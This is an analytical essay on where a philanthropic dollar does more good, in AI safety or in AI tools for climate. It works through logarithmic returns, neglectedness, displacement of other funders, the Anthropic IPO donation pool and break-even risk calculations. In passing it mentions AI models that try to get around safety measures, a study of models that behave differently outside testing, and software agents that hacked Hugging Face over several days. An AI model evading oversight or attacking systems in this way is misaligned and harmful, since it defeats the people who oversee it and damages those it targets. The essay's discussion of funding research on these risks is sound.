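The same facts support the opposite conclusion. Investors keep funding AI climate tools because customers buy them, which suggests the tools work. In an essay on neglectedness, Donny Feng makes a similar case for solar power, which looks crowded but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng expects further investment to make earlier investment more valuable, because it builds the grid connections, storage and supporting industries that all solar power depends on.

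Each argument holds for some of the money. A second forecasting tool for the same grid adds little, but a new solar farm on that grid makes the first tool more useful. Existing money therefore lowers the value of a new grant when it funds the same work, and can raise that value when it funds something that makes the work more useful.

### Logarithmic returns

The standard way to put a number on the objection is to assume that a field receiving R dollars produces a benefit of

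$$B(R) = k \ln R$$

where k is a constant for that field. Doubling the money then always adds the same benefit, k ln 2 or about 0.69k, whether the field grows from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

$$\frac{dB}{dR} = \frac{k}{R}$$

A field with ten times the money gets a tenth of the benefit from one more dollar. Of the three factors, 1/R is neglectedness and k is scale times tractability, so k was $1 billion in the earlier example of a $10 billion problem.

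Cotton-Barratt explains why real fields might follow this curve. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, and about as many cost $1–10 million to solve as cost $10–100 million. If the harder problems aren't generally more valuable, solving either group does about the same good, but the second group costs ten times as much.

His numerical example has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes one unit of work and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units. If researchers start with the easiest, the next problem takes one unit plus 5% of all the work done so far. It takes 11 units after 200 units of work and 51 units after 1,000. Each unit of work is therefore 4.6 times less productive after five times as much work, close to the factor of five that k/R predicts.

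Researchers usually don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also tried spreading the work equally over all the unsolved ones. In that case, the first 200 units of work solve 16 problems and the first 1,000 solve 58, and between those two points the value of another unit falls by a factor of about four. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it falls by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the two that k/R predicts, because few problems remain and each gets more of the effort. With 200 problems instead of 100, that factor is 1.9. He doubts that this matters much in practice, since work in a real field tends to raise new questions.

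The pattern fails early and late in a field's life. In the easiest-first version, the next problem costs two units after researchers have spent 20 and three after they have spent 40, so doubling the money cuts the value of the next unit by only a third. Once they have solved all 100 problems, more money achieves nothing. The pattern also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the rest. His companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), describes cases where he sees the pattern in practice.

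### What the formula gives for the two fields

Suppose that k is the same for every field, and that philanthropists give $200 million a year to AI for climate. The grants they have announced come to at most $140 million, so this allows for some that are missing from the list. The results depend on which money the donor counts:

| AI safety money | Climate money | Where the next dollar does more good |
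|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion, expected philanthropy | $200 million, philanthropy for AI for climate | Climate, by 9 times |
| About $2.2 billion, all sources | $11–15 billion, including private investment in AI for climate | Safety, by 5–7 times |
| $1.85 billion, expected philanthropy | $15 billion, all climate philanthropy | Safety, by 8 times |

Each ratio is also the factor by which the two values of k must differ to cancel the result. In the first row, the safety dollar does more good if k for safety is more than about nine times k for AI for climate. If k for safety is 20 times as large, the safety dollar does roughly twice as much good. In the last row, the climate dollar does more good only if k for climate as a whole is more than eight times k for safety.

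Equal k can't be a sensible assumption for both of those rows. Together they imply that a dollar for AI climate tools does 75 times as much good as a dollar for climate charities in general, because $15 billion is 75 times $200 million. k is probably much larger for climate as a whole, since machine learning can help with only part of the problem. If the next dollar does equal good in AI tools and in other climate work, then k for climate as a whole is 75 times k for AI tools, and the last row would favour climate by nine to one, as the first does.

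The middle row comes closest to the original objection, but it includes money that shouldn't lower the value of a grant. Investors' spending on electric car chargers, for example, gives charging software more cars to schedule, so it raises k for the software and shouldn't count towards R.

### Past and future money

Annual totals leave out what earlier donors paid for. A solved research problem stays solved, so the next research dollar goes to the problems left after all past spending. That is why Cotton-Barratt's model of a single funder divides by total spending to date.

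Future money matters because much research would happen later anyway. In Cotton-Barratt's model with several funders, researchers find a solution once total spending reaches some unknown amount. An extra $1 million today brings the solution forward by the time other funders would take to spend $1 million when it arrives. At $1.85 billion a year, AI safety funders spend that much in about five hours, so the solution comes about five hours sooner. If they are spending $10 billion a year when the solution arrives, it comes less than one hour sooner.

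A deadline can lower the value of an extra dollar. Suppose a safety method is useful only if researchers find it before a company builds a certain AI system, five years from now. Funders have spent about $3.5 billion on AI safety so far, and suppose they add $2 billion a year until then. The gift matters only if it causes researchers to find the method in time, so the donor should divide k by the $13.5 billion total at the deadline. An extra dollar is then worth about a quarter of what it would be if the donor divided k by today's total.

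Discounting today's dollar because more money is expected later is too harsh if early money makes later money more productive, for example by training the researchers whom later funders will pay. The discount also assumes that the later money will arrive. Many expected donations depend on AI companies going public, and a donor who fears a catastrophe before then should mostly ignore those donations.

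### When neglect is a bad sign

So far k has been a known number, but a donor only has an estimate, and other funders may have a better one. If the true constant is k + u, where k is the donor's estimate and u is whatever the donor has missed, the expected value of the next dollar is

$$\frac{k + E(u \mid R)}{R}$$

E(u | R) is the error the donor should expect in their own estimate, given how much everyone else is spending. If other funders choose at random, their spending carries no information, so the term is zero and the formula reduces to k/R again. But if they are well informed and want the same things as the donor, low spending suggests that the donor's estimate is too high.

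Suppose the donor estimates that k is $1 billion for two fields, one with $100 million of funding and the other with $500 million. The formula k/R then gives $10 of good per extra dollar in the smaller field and $2 in the larger. But suppose the other funders know the true values of k and have moved their money until the last dollar does $4 of good in both fields. The true values must then be $400 million and $2 billion, and the smaller field isn't a better choice. If the donor thinks the other funders are equally likely to know the true values or to know nothing about them, the expected values are $7 and $3. The smaller field is still better, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of five.

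It therefore matters what the other funders want. Private investors want a profit, and they ignore contrail avoidance because airlines won't pay for it. That isn't evidence about how much warming it would prevent, so a donor who cares about warming can safely treat this kind of neglect as an opportunity.

Coefficient Giving's aims are much closer to those of a cause-neutral donor. It is on track to commit about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, which suggests that it still sees good projects to fund. This is a reason to raise the estimate of k for safety, which offsets part of the fall in k/R. In AI for climate, philanthropy is small partly because grid operators and other companies can buy the profitable tools themselves, so the ninefold advantage in the first row doesn't apply to those tools.

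### Thresholds and increasing returns

A field can also be so neglected that the first dollars do little. *A cause can be too neglected* explains that people who start work on a new problem have to build up knowledge from scratch, hire beginners and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. In climate adaptation, for example, a researcher looking into extreme heat for a prize competition ruled it out as an area for giving because there seemed to be no organisations to give to.

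Politics has sharper thresholds. A bill that falls one vote short doesn't become law, so a $9 million campaign may achieve nothing when another $1 million would have been enough to pass it. This applies to both causes, whether the vote is on auditing AI models or on a carbon tax.

But an unknown threshold can still give diminishing returns on average. Suppose the cost of passing a law lies somewhere between $1 million and $1,024 million, and is equally likely to fall within any of the ten doublings in that range. Going from $1 million to $2 million adds ten percentage points to the chance of success for an extra $1 million, while going from $512 million to $1,024 million adds the same ten points for an extra $512 million. The chance of success therefore follows the logarithmic pattern, even though the law either passes or doesn't.

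A donor who knows roughly where the threshold lies should not use the formula. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million wasn't going to vaccinate billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Even so, a small early grant can be worthwhile if it persuades others to provide the rest.

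Feng's argument about solar power relies on learning, which lowers costs as an industry grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that buyers have spent $1 trillion on solar panels and that each 1% added to this total lowers the price by 0.3%. Another $1 million lowers the price by 0.00003%, which saves buyers $300,000 if they then spend another $1 trillion. If past and future spending were both ten times larger, the same $1 million would lower the price by a tenth as much, but the lower price would apply to ten times as much spending, so buyers would still save $300,000.

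In that case, existing money doesn't lower the value of the next dollar, as long as the market keeps growing in proportion. This supports Feng's claim that k/R can badly undervalue gifts to a crowded field, but it doesn't show that returns are increasing. The benefit also comes from buying panels, which few donors do on a scale that matters.

Existing money helps the nonprofit's tool in a different way, because earlier funders have already paid for the British code that it can adapt.

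### How far tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that the tractability part of k usually varies within a factor of 100. This matters because if k could differ between problems by any amount, knowing how much money each receives would be almost useless for comparing the value of the next dollar.

Kwa starts with a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10% of it. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, but people rarely find such opportunities in important, neglected areas. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to solve 10% of it. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that even on a project as hard as starting a Mars colony. Most problems people seriously consider should therefore fall between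 these extremes.

Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion with a formula for the good done per research dollar:

$$\frac{B}{R} \times \frac{p}{\ln(y/z)}$$

B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. For nuclear fusion, he tries $1 trillion for B, $5 billion for R, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's. That gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. If he has underestimated the difficulty a hundredfold, and success requires 10,000 times today's total, the estimate only halves, to about $11.

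There are exceptions. Nobody funds teleportation research, because teleportation may be impossible and, even if it isn't, researchers have no plan for achieving it. Other work, such as clearing a huge pile of rubbish, gets no harder as it proceeds, so each dollar buys about the same progress until the job is done. Commenters on Kwa's post also asked whether alignment might be unusually hard. One estimated that researchers had already spent 100,000 hours on it without agreeing on a solution.

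Even if Kwa is right that tractability varies by at most a factor of 100, a difference in tractability alone could reverse every row of the table, where the ratios are only between five and nine. His argument matters more when funding differs by a factor of 1,000, as it does between AI safety and all spending on climate. If the two problems were equally large, an extra dollar would still do about ten times as much good in AI safety, even if climate were 100 times more tractable. But the problems may also differ in scale, and Kwa's argument doesn't limit by how much.

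Widening the definition of a problem also makes the limit of 100 easy to misuse. Suppose the university group describes its aim as securing humanity's long-term future instead of finding out whether models behave the same way outside testing. The new aim might be 1,000 times as valuable and receive hardly any more money. If a donor then assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, the proposal looks ten times better, though the group would run the same study.

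### Neglected niches

Even a well-funded field can contain work that almost nobody funds. According to Founders Pledge, in late 2024 right-of-centre groups working on climate and clean energy in the United States received a combined total of only about $30 million a year, while some individual left-of-centre groups received more than ten times that amount. Political loyalty explains this gap better than the quality of the work does, because donors who back one party's climate groups may not want to give to the other's. That makes the gap more promising to fill than one that well-informed funders have considered and decided not to fund.

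Founders Pledge also points out that climate philanthropy concentrates on the United States and Europe, while young coal plants in Asia's emerging economies could emit more than 100 billion tonnes over their remaining lives.

New money lowers the value of the next dollar faster in a small niche. Founders Pledge's $22.8 million grant to build up right-of-centre groups equalled about three-quarters of a year's funding for that niche. If the groups spent it all in one year on top of their usual $30 million, then by the formula the next dollar would be worth 43% less than before. They plan to spread the work over several years, so the actual fall should be smaller.

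A donor can also find a neglected niche in any field by drawing a small enough boundary. Almost nobody funds AI solar forecasting for one province, but the possible benefit is limited to that province too, so k shrinks along with R. AI for climate, at $200 million, is itself a niche within climate philanthropy. Its small size is a good reason to look for missed opportunities there, and a donor who finds one should be able to explain why others missed it.

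### Drawing in other money, or displacing it

A grant can change how much other people give. Suppose each dollar from the donor leads others to add m dollars, with m negative if they withdraw money. If a dollar does v of good here and the other funders' money would have done w elsewhere, then the total effect of the donor's dollar is

$$v + m(v - w)$$

Suppose v is $10 and each dollar given draws in another $3. If that $3 would otherwise have done $1 of good per dollar, w is $1 and the gift is worth $37 per dollar. If it would otherwise have gone to an equally good charity, w is also $10 and the gift is worth only $10 per dollar.

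The best evidence from climate technology comes from US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared applicants ranked just above the cut-off for an award with those just below it. Officials rank the applicants before they know where the cut-off will fall, so the two groups should be similar apart from the money. An early award, worth up to $150,000 by 2013, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In a 2014 version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, the chance rose from 10% to 19%.

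The effect was stronger for firms that were short of cash. Howell also found that investors probably weren't just treating the award as a sign of quality. In this case, the money seems to have mattered more than the endorsement, which is relevant to a donor who hopes to attract others by endorsing a project.

Later awards of up to $1 million did much less. They slightly increased patents but had no other measurable effect, according to Howell's summary of her research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of the early winners never applied for the larger award, and the firms that didn't apply were more likely to have venture capital already, so the weak result may partly reflect who applied.

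Repeat winners also gained less: *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) found that each previous award reduced the effect of a new one on a firm's patents by 20%. Among larger firms that win many awards, the grants seem to replace private money. Howell's slides for the National Academies cite an older study by Wallsten, of 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants, that found such displacement more generally.

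Howell's comparison shows that a grant moves venture capital towards the winning firm, but an investor who backs the winner may have less to put into another clean-energy firm. In that case, w in the formula could be close to v. Some of the grants also came from the department's fossil energy office, so some of the winners were working on oil or coal.

*The Effects of Corporate Investment and Public Grants on Climate and Energy* (Kennedy, Edwards and Doblinger, 2024) covers a broader group of 2,910 American climate-technology start-ups. It finds no significant link between public grants and a firm's later sale or stock-market listing. Among publicly funded firms, however, the rate of such exits was 155% higher when a corporation also invested and 78% higher when other private investors did. These are correlations, and corporations may simply choose the more promising firms.

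Carbon removal may be a larger example. A group of companies set up Frontier in 2022 to promise future purchases from firms that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that more than 350 new corporate buyers have since entered the market and bought almost four million tonnes. Some probably followed Frontier's lead, but without a comparison nobody can tell how many would have bought anyway.

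In AI for climate, Open Climate Fix won its Google grant shortly before Britain's grid operator (then called National Grid ESO) announced their joint solar forecasting project. Google's money may have helped attract the operator's. The proposal from the donor's nonprofit comes at a later stage, with a proven idea and a $1 million budget, so it more closely resembles the larger awards in Howell's research than the early ones that attracted investors.

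How much displacement reduces the value of a donor's dollar also depends on what the other funder does with the freed money. Suppose again that v is $10, and there is a 75% chance someone else would have paid for the project, so m is −0.75. If the other funder is a grid operator who would spend the freed money on something with no climate benefit, w is zero and the donor's dollar does $2.50 of good. If it is an AI safety funder with another project worth $8 per dollar, the donor's dollar does $8.50 of good.

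The university group's study probably resembles the second case, because its most likely funders have many other alignment projects they could support. The UK AI Security Institute's programme, for example, turned down more than 700 applications. Replacing another funder's money is therefore less of a concern for this study than for the solar forecast, but the donor should still ask both applicants who else might pay and what that funder would do with the money instead.

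## What more money can buy in AI safety now

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the AI teams at Coefficient Giving, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. He argued that most of that money depends on a tiny number of people who can find and check good projects. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. For each grantmaker his organisation fails to hire, that much money usually goes unspent for another year.

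Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but he had also just extended the deadline because too few people had applied. If he is right, an extra $1 million given to a large funder may sit unspent in its account.

### The dispute over unfunded groups

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), replied that he could immediately name five groups able to absorb another $10 million each. Three of them, Palisade, Apollo and METR, test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The other two are MATS, a fellowship programme, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He said that SFF hires people like him for a month or two, and that they allocate millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that either this is easy enough for Coefficient Giving to do too, or it is so hard that SFF should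 stop.

Muehlhauser answered that a group can do good work and still lack money for any of four reasons:

- It would do some good with more money, but too little per dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar, the lowest expected good per dollar at which it will still make a grant.
- It wants a wider mix of funders, and other funders' money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't re-examine every group every few months.
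- It is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

Only the funding bar gives other donors a reason to hold back. Alexander's standard was much lower: he claimed only that the extra money would do more good than harm. A $10 million grant that does $11 million of good would meet that standard. Another commenter said that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year. The exchange shows that there are gaps, but not that there are $50 million of outstanding opportunities.

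The staff shortage also does less harm than one might infer from Muehlhauser's figures, because the unspent money can still be granted later. If a year's delay makes a grant 10% less useful, a grantmaker who gets $30 million out one year earlier adds as much as a new $3 million gift, plus any gain from choosing better projects. The loss would be far more than 10% if dangerous AI arrived during the delay.

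Coefficient Giving has been making grants faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on its work.

### What the largest grants pay for

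Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution launched in June and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the total, $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant pays researchers well above the usual nonprofit rate. It also pays for AI models that help with theoretical research and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments.

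Part of the grant pays people who already worked on alignment. Resolution's founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit, so the grant deserves credit only for what they achieve beyond what they would have done in their old jobs. The institute's team also ran the Alignment Project, so Resolution has taken experienced people from one of the university group's most likely funders.

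Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. It works on AI control, which means safety measures that still work if a model tries to get around them. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress, will receive $68 million over three years, more than two and a half times as much per year as before. It is roughly tripling its capacity and adding work on the economics of AI.

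These grants show that good groups will accept tens of millions of dollars, but it is too early to know whether they can use that much as well as they used smaller sums. That depends partly on computing, which lets a group spend much more without hiring anyone. Suppose a group can find only 20 good researchers and spends $400,000 a year on each, or $8 million in total. If each researcher also has a use for $1 million of computing a year, the group can spend $28 million.

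Experiments that need a lot of computing could absorb more money, but one contributor to the forum discussion *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut* would give them very little more, because AI companies already run many of them. The contributor also doubts that they address the hardest problem, a sudden jump in AI's abilities after which methods that worked on earlier models stop working.

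The first point is weaker for groups that study questions companies have little reason to answer. Resolution also plans no large training runs, and it expects automated theory to work partly because researchers have more ways to check theoretical results than experimental ones.

Computing power is getting cheaper, which gives safety groups a reason to delay buying it, as with the climate tools. But a group that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years has less reason to wait.

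New organisations also let the field use more money. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* estimates that perhaps most useful activities have no significant project working on them. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. Muehlhauser wants someone to start a credible scorecard of AI companies and to develop technology for verifying international agreements.

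Adding up what existing groups could spend therefore underestimates the field's room for more funding, which is the amount it could spend effectively on top of what it already expects to receive. But a donor can't fund a scorecard until somebody agrees to run it, and finding that person takes far more staff time per dollar granted than answering an application.

### Can outside donors still do better?

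According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), donors who ask the organization for advice can typically fund work that is 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal safety grants of its main backer, Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

The organisation's first reason was that Good Ventures turns down some strong projects, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Second, policy groups benefit from donors whose politics or nationality suits them, so a group that lobbies in Brussels may prefer European money. Third, a few funders dominate the field, and other donors can correct their mistakes. For example, Coefficient Giving was slow to expand its technical safety grants, but a smaller fund was already paying for some of that work.

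Many grantees also want to get less than half their money from any one source, so $1 from an outsider can allow Good Ventures to give about $1 more. This helps explain how an opening could be twice as good. Suppose a project does 1.5 units of good per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1. The outsider's dollar does 1.5 units directly and another 0.5 by moving a Good Ventures dollar from the marginal grant to the project, for a total of 2.

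Coefficient Giving's last reason was that AI safety as a whole is underfunded. That may be true, but it can't explain the 2–5 times difference, because underfunding would make Good Ventures' own marginal grants more valuable too. Coefficient Giving didn't publish a calculation, and it has an interest in attracting donors to its advice service.

The claim is also harder to apply now, because it compares outside openings with Coefficient Giving's marginal grant, which has changed as the organisation's commitments have nearly tripled since 2025. If the available projects had stayed the same, logarithmic returns would mean that the marginal grant now does about a third as much good per dollar as before. An opening 2–5 times as good as today's marginal grant would then do 0.7–1.8 times as much good per dollar as the marginal grant did in 2025. But the projects have changed, because Coefficient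 Giving keeps encouraging groups to plan bigger and helping to found new ones.

Some of the original reasons still hold despite the growth. In May 2026, Muehlhauser still described outside money as scarcer. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. A donor with no ties to the industry may therefore be especially valuable to METR, even if the rest of the field has plenty of money.

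Ordinary technical research is less likely to need an outside donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the backers of one research group. The university group's study would suit several of the same funders, so the donor shouldn't assume it is even twice as good as Coefficient Giving's marginal grant.

### The money from AI company staff

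Safety charities were waiting for share sales at two companies, and one of them, Anthropic, went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme to donate shares. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. At the closing price on 23 November, the pledges and matching shares were worth about $70 billion.

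Two other sources could be larger. Anthropic put shares worth about $74 billion into a company fund for public benefit, but has announced no timetable for giving the money away. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Those pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money.

All of these sums are for charity in general. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that groups working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. A tenth of the staff's $70 billion, spread over ten years, would add $700 million a year to AI safety funding, more than a third of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. A hundredth would add $70 million a year, less than half of the Resolution grant.

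Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, many will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction when they contribute and choose charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay in them for years.

Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that if much more money is coming, a dollar given before it arrives is worth more. But a group that grows because it expects money can end up worse off if the money never comes. This happened to some charities in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after its founders had promised them grants. Anthropic has real products and revenue, so a repeat of FTX is unlikely, but its share price could still fall by half.

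The philosopher William MacAskill would save most of the money for a period when AI progress becomes extremely fast, while spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on what looks good now. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* replies that funders can't easily jump from small amounts to huge ones, and that money given now has more time to take effect. Those reasons support early spending on training people or building organisations more strongly than early spending on computing.

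The new money may also favour some kinds of safety work over others. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, expects evaluation, alignment research and practical governance to do well, while groups that want to halt AI development probably won't. Evaluators may also find it harder to criticise a company when their donors own its shares. Staff who know the technology might choose better projects than other donors, but a donor with no shares in the industry is clearly better placed to fund outside scrutiny of it.

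### Research or advocacy

Michael Dickens, in a review commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, argues that political advocacy needs money much more than research does. Safety research helps only if companies or governments adopt it, yet by his quick estimates, advocacy and other work on adoption get less than 10% as much funding as research. He also cites a count, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three people researching AI governance for each person advocating it. Dickens spent three months on the review and has no background in policy, so these figures are rough.

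The law gives some reason to expect such a gap. American charities can do only limited lobbying and can't take part in election campaigns. Other groups can lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible, and most foundations and donor-advised funds avoid them or can't fund them. Much of the money from AI company staff will therefore go more easily to research than to lobbying, which could widen the gap.

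The missing deduction also makes advocacy more expensive for the donor. For someone who deducts charitable gifts at 35%, giving $1 million to a research charity costs about $650,000 after tax. The same after-tax cost funds only $650,000 of lobbying, so the lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

Advocacy groups have received some large sums since Dickens wrote. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that the group doesn't use the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

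Although safety advocates are outspent, another dollar for advocacy may not do much. If opponents matched each extra dollar, most of its effect might disappear. A well-funded campaign can also win a bad law. Dickens worries less about that because legislatures can amend laws and, in his reading of history, weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not.

His argument is strongest for work that large funders can't support. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from early 2025, gives the example of political campaigns, which foundations can't contribute to. It also mentions more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear under American influence. Such groups may remain short of money even if AI safety funding doubles again.

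### How a safety grant could backfire

Safety money could make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. A method that makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell. Training programmes teach skills that AI companies want, and some graduates join those companies. Dickens thinks people who stressed AI's future importance encouraged others to build it. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post called Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight, although nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without it.

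A grant should be judged by how much safer it makes AI relative to how much it speeds up AI companies. It isn't enough to reply, as many do, that these companies spend so much that one grant can hardly speed them up, because the grant's effect on safety is also small.

Suppose a study lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten in a million but brings dangerous AI forward by one hour. If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance by one percentage point, losing an hour raises it by about one in a million, so the study is still clearly worthwhile. If the study brought dangerous AI forward by ten hours, it would do slightly more harm than good.

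Work that is useful for safety but hardly improves products has the best ratio of safety benefit to AI acceleration. The university group's study might qualify if it only finds out when models stop following instructions. If it also finds a cheap way to make models better at following them, companies will want to use it in their products, and the grant will probably speed up AI development somewhat.

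Another objection is that successful safety work may leave the world less prepared for a large failure, because it prevents the small ones that would make governments act. Accidents alarm people, who then demand more precautions, which lead to fewer accidents and less alarm. In one recent accident, OpenAI's software agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. If a grant had prevented that, companies might have felt less pressure to improve security.

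But a warning helps only if people respond well, and governments may ignore an accident or pass a law that wouldn't have prevented it. The next accident also may not be small. If the university group finds that a model disobeys its developers outside testing, it can publish the result as a warning before an accident hurts anyone.

The objection is strongest against grants that help companies quietly fix visible faults. These grants were already among the weaker choices because companies would probably pay for the fixes themselves.

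### Gifts of $1,000, $1 million and $100 million

Someone giving $1,000 can't spend long choosing, because ten hours of research at $50 an hour would use up half the value of the gift. Coefficient Giving's tailored advice is for people who give at least $250,000 a year. Manifund lets small donors back individual projects and publishes every grant. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, so $1,000 would cover about 4% of an average grant. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, but in August 2026 Manifund warned that the fund's payments might be late.

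Lobbying groups are also a reasonable choice at this size. An American who itemises deductions and earns over $200,000 gets no federal deduction for the first $1,000 of giving, so a gift to a lobbying group costs no more than one to a charity.

With $1 million, the donor can get advice from Coefficient Giving and ask whether another funder would match the gift. The donor should also ask whether specialists have already rejected the university group's proposal.

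Suppose half of such proposals are good and do $10 of good per dollar, while the rest are weak and do $1. A proposal that nobody had time to read then has an expected value of $5.50 per dollar. If specialists reject 90% of the weak proposals and 20% of the good ones, a rejected proposal has only an 18% chance of being good, and its expected value is about $2.60 per dollar.

A gift of $100 million is large enough to justify hiring staff. By Muehlhauser's figures, one to three grantmakers could direct it within a year. At $400,000 each, they would cost at most 1.2% of the gift, and avoiding one bad $5 million grant would more than cover that. It would make sense to hire people who disagree with Coefficient Giving about something important, since they are more likely to notice what it has missed.

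Giving the $100 million to Redwood, Epoch and Resolution would be quicker, but some of it would probably replace money Coefficient Giving would have given. The donor could instead fund several new organisations over a few years and, as with Resolution, release part of each grant only once the organisation has hired people who can use it.

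## Putting the two benefits in the same units

To compare the nonprofit's solar forecast with the university group's study, the donor can put a money value on both benefits and work out how much the study would have to lower the risk of catastrophe to do as much good as the forecast.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a $1 million climate grant cuts emissions at $10 a tonne, for a total of 100,000 tonnes. The social cost of carbon, the estimated harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, is about $190. The grant therefore does about $19 million of good.

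Suppose also that the life of each of the 8 billion people alive now is worth $2 million, or $16 quadrillion in total. To match the climate grant, a $1 million safety grant must lower the probability of human extinction by

$$\frac{19 \times 10^{6}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about 1.2 in a billion. People who make such comparisons usually count basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk per $1 billion. In those units the threshold is 0.012.

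The donor's solar forecast would cost $10 per tonne if it saved an expected 10,000 tonnes a year, as in the earlier example, for ten years. That is close to published estimates for contrail avoidance and Britain's solar tool. Climate policy work may be far cheaper. At $0.10 a tonne, the same $1 million would save 10 million tonnes and do $1.9 billion of good, which raises the threshold 100-fold to 1.2 basis points per $1 billion.

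The value of a life used here comes from Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which suggests $50,000–100,000 for each year of life. At the lower figure, 40 more years are worth $2 million. Scaling Jones's $10 million for an American life to the world's average income, which is roughly a seventh of America's, gives a similar value of about $1.5 million.

| Change to the example | Break-even cut in risk from $1 million | Basis points per $1 billion |
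|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 in a billion | 0.012 |
| Emissions cuts cost $0.10 a tonne | 120 in a billion | 1.2 |
| Social cost of carbon is $120 | 0.75 in a billion | 0.0075 |
| Social cost of carbon is $340 | 2.1 in a billion | 0.021 |
| A life is worth $10 million | 0.24 in a billion | 0.0024 |
| Extinction would come in 20 years, discounted at 2% a year | 1.8 in a billion | 0.018 |
| Count deaths instead of dollars | 2.8 in a billion | 0.028 |

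The last row counts deaths prevented, without putting a price on life. It uses an estimate that each tonne emitted in 2020 causes 0.000226 temperature-related deaths by 2100. At that rate, avoiding 100,000 tonnes of emissions prevents about 23 deaths, equal to 2.8 billionths of the people alive now.

A risk of 1.2 in a billion is hard to picture, but it can be restated as the effect of doubling the whole field. With logarithmic returns, a grant made today breaks even if doubling the $3.5 billion spent on AI safety so far would lower the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points. If the risk is now 1%, the doubling would have to lower it to 0.9997%, or to 0.97% to match climate work at $0.10 a tonne.

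The calculation doesn't show that any safety grant achieves the first of those, however easy it sounds, and some grants might raise the risk instead.

The $10 climate grant is also a low standard for a cause-neutral donor. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* cites GiveWell's estimate that global health charities can save a life for $4,500. At that price, $1 million saves about 220 lives. Valued at $2 million each, those lives are worth $440 million, 23 times as much as the climate grant's benefit. To match that, a safety grant would have to reduce risk by about 0.28 basis points per $1 billion.

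Sempere explains the underlying mistake with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would have been foolish to pay that much when he could buy one for under $500. Likewise, a life may be worth $2 million, but a donor who can save one for $4,500 shouldn't pay $2 million.

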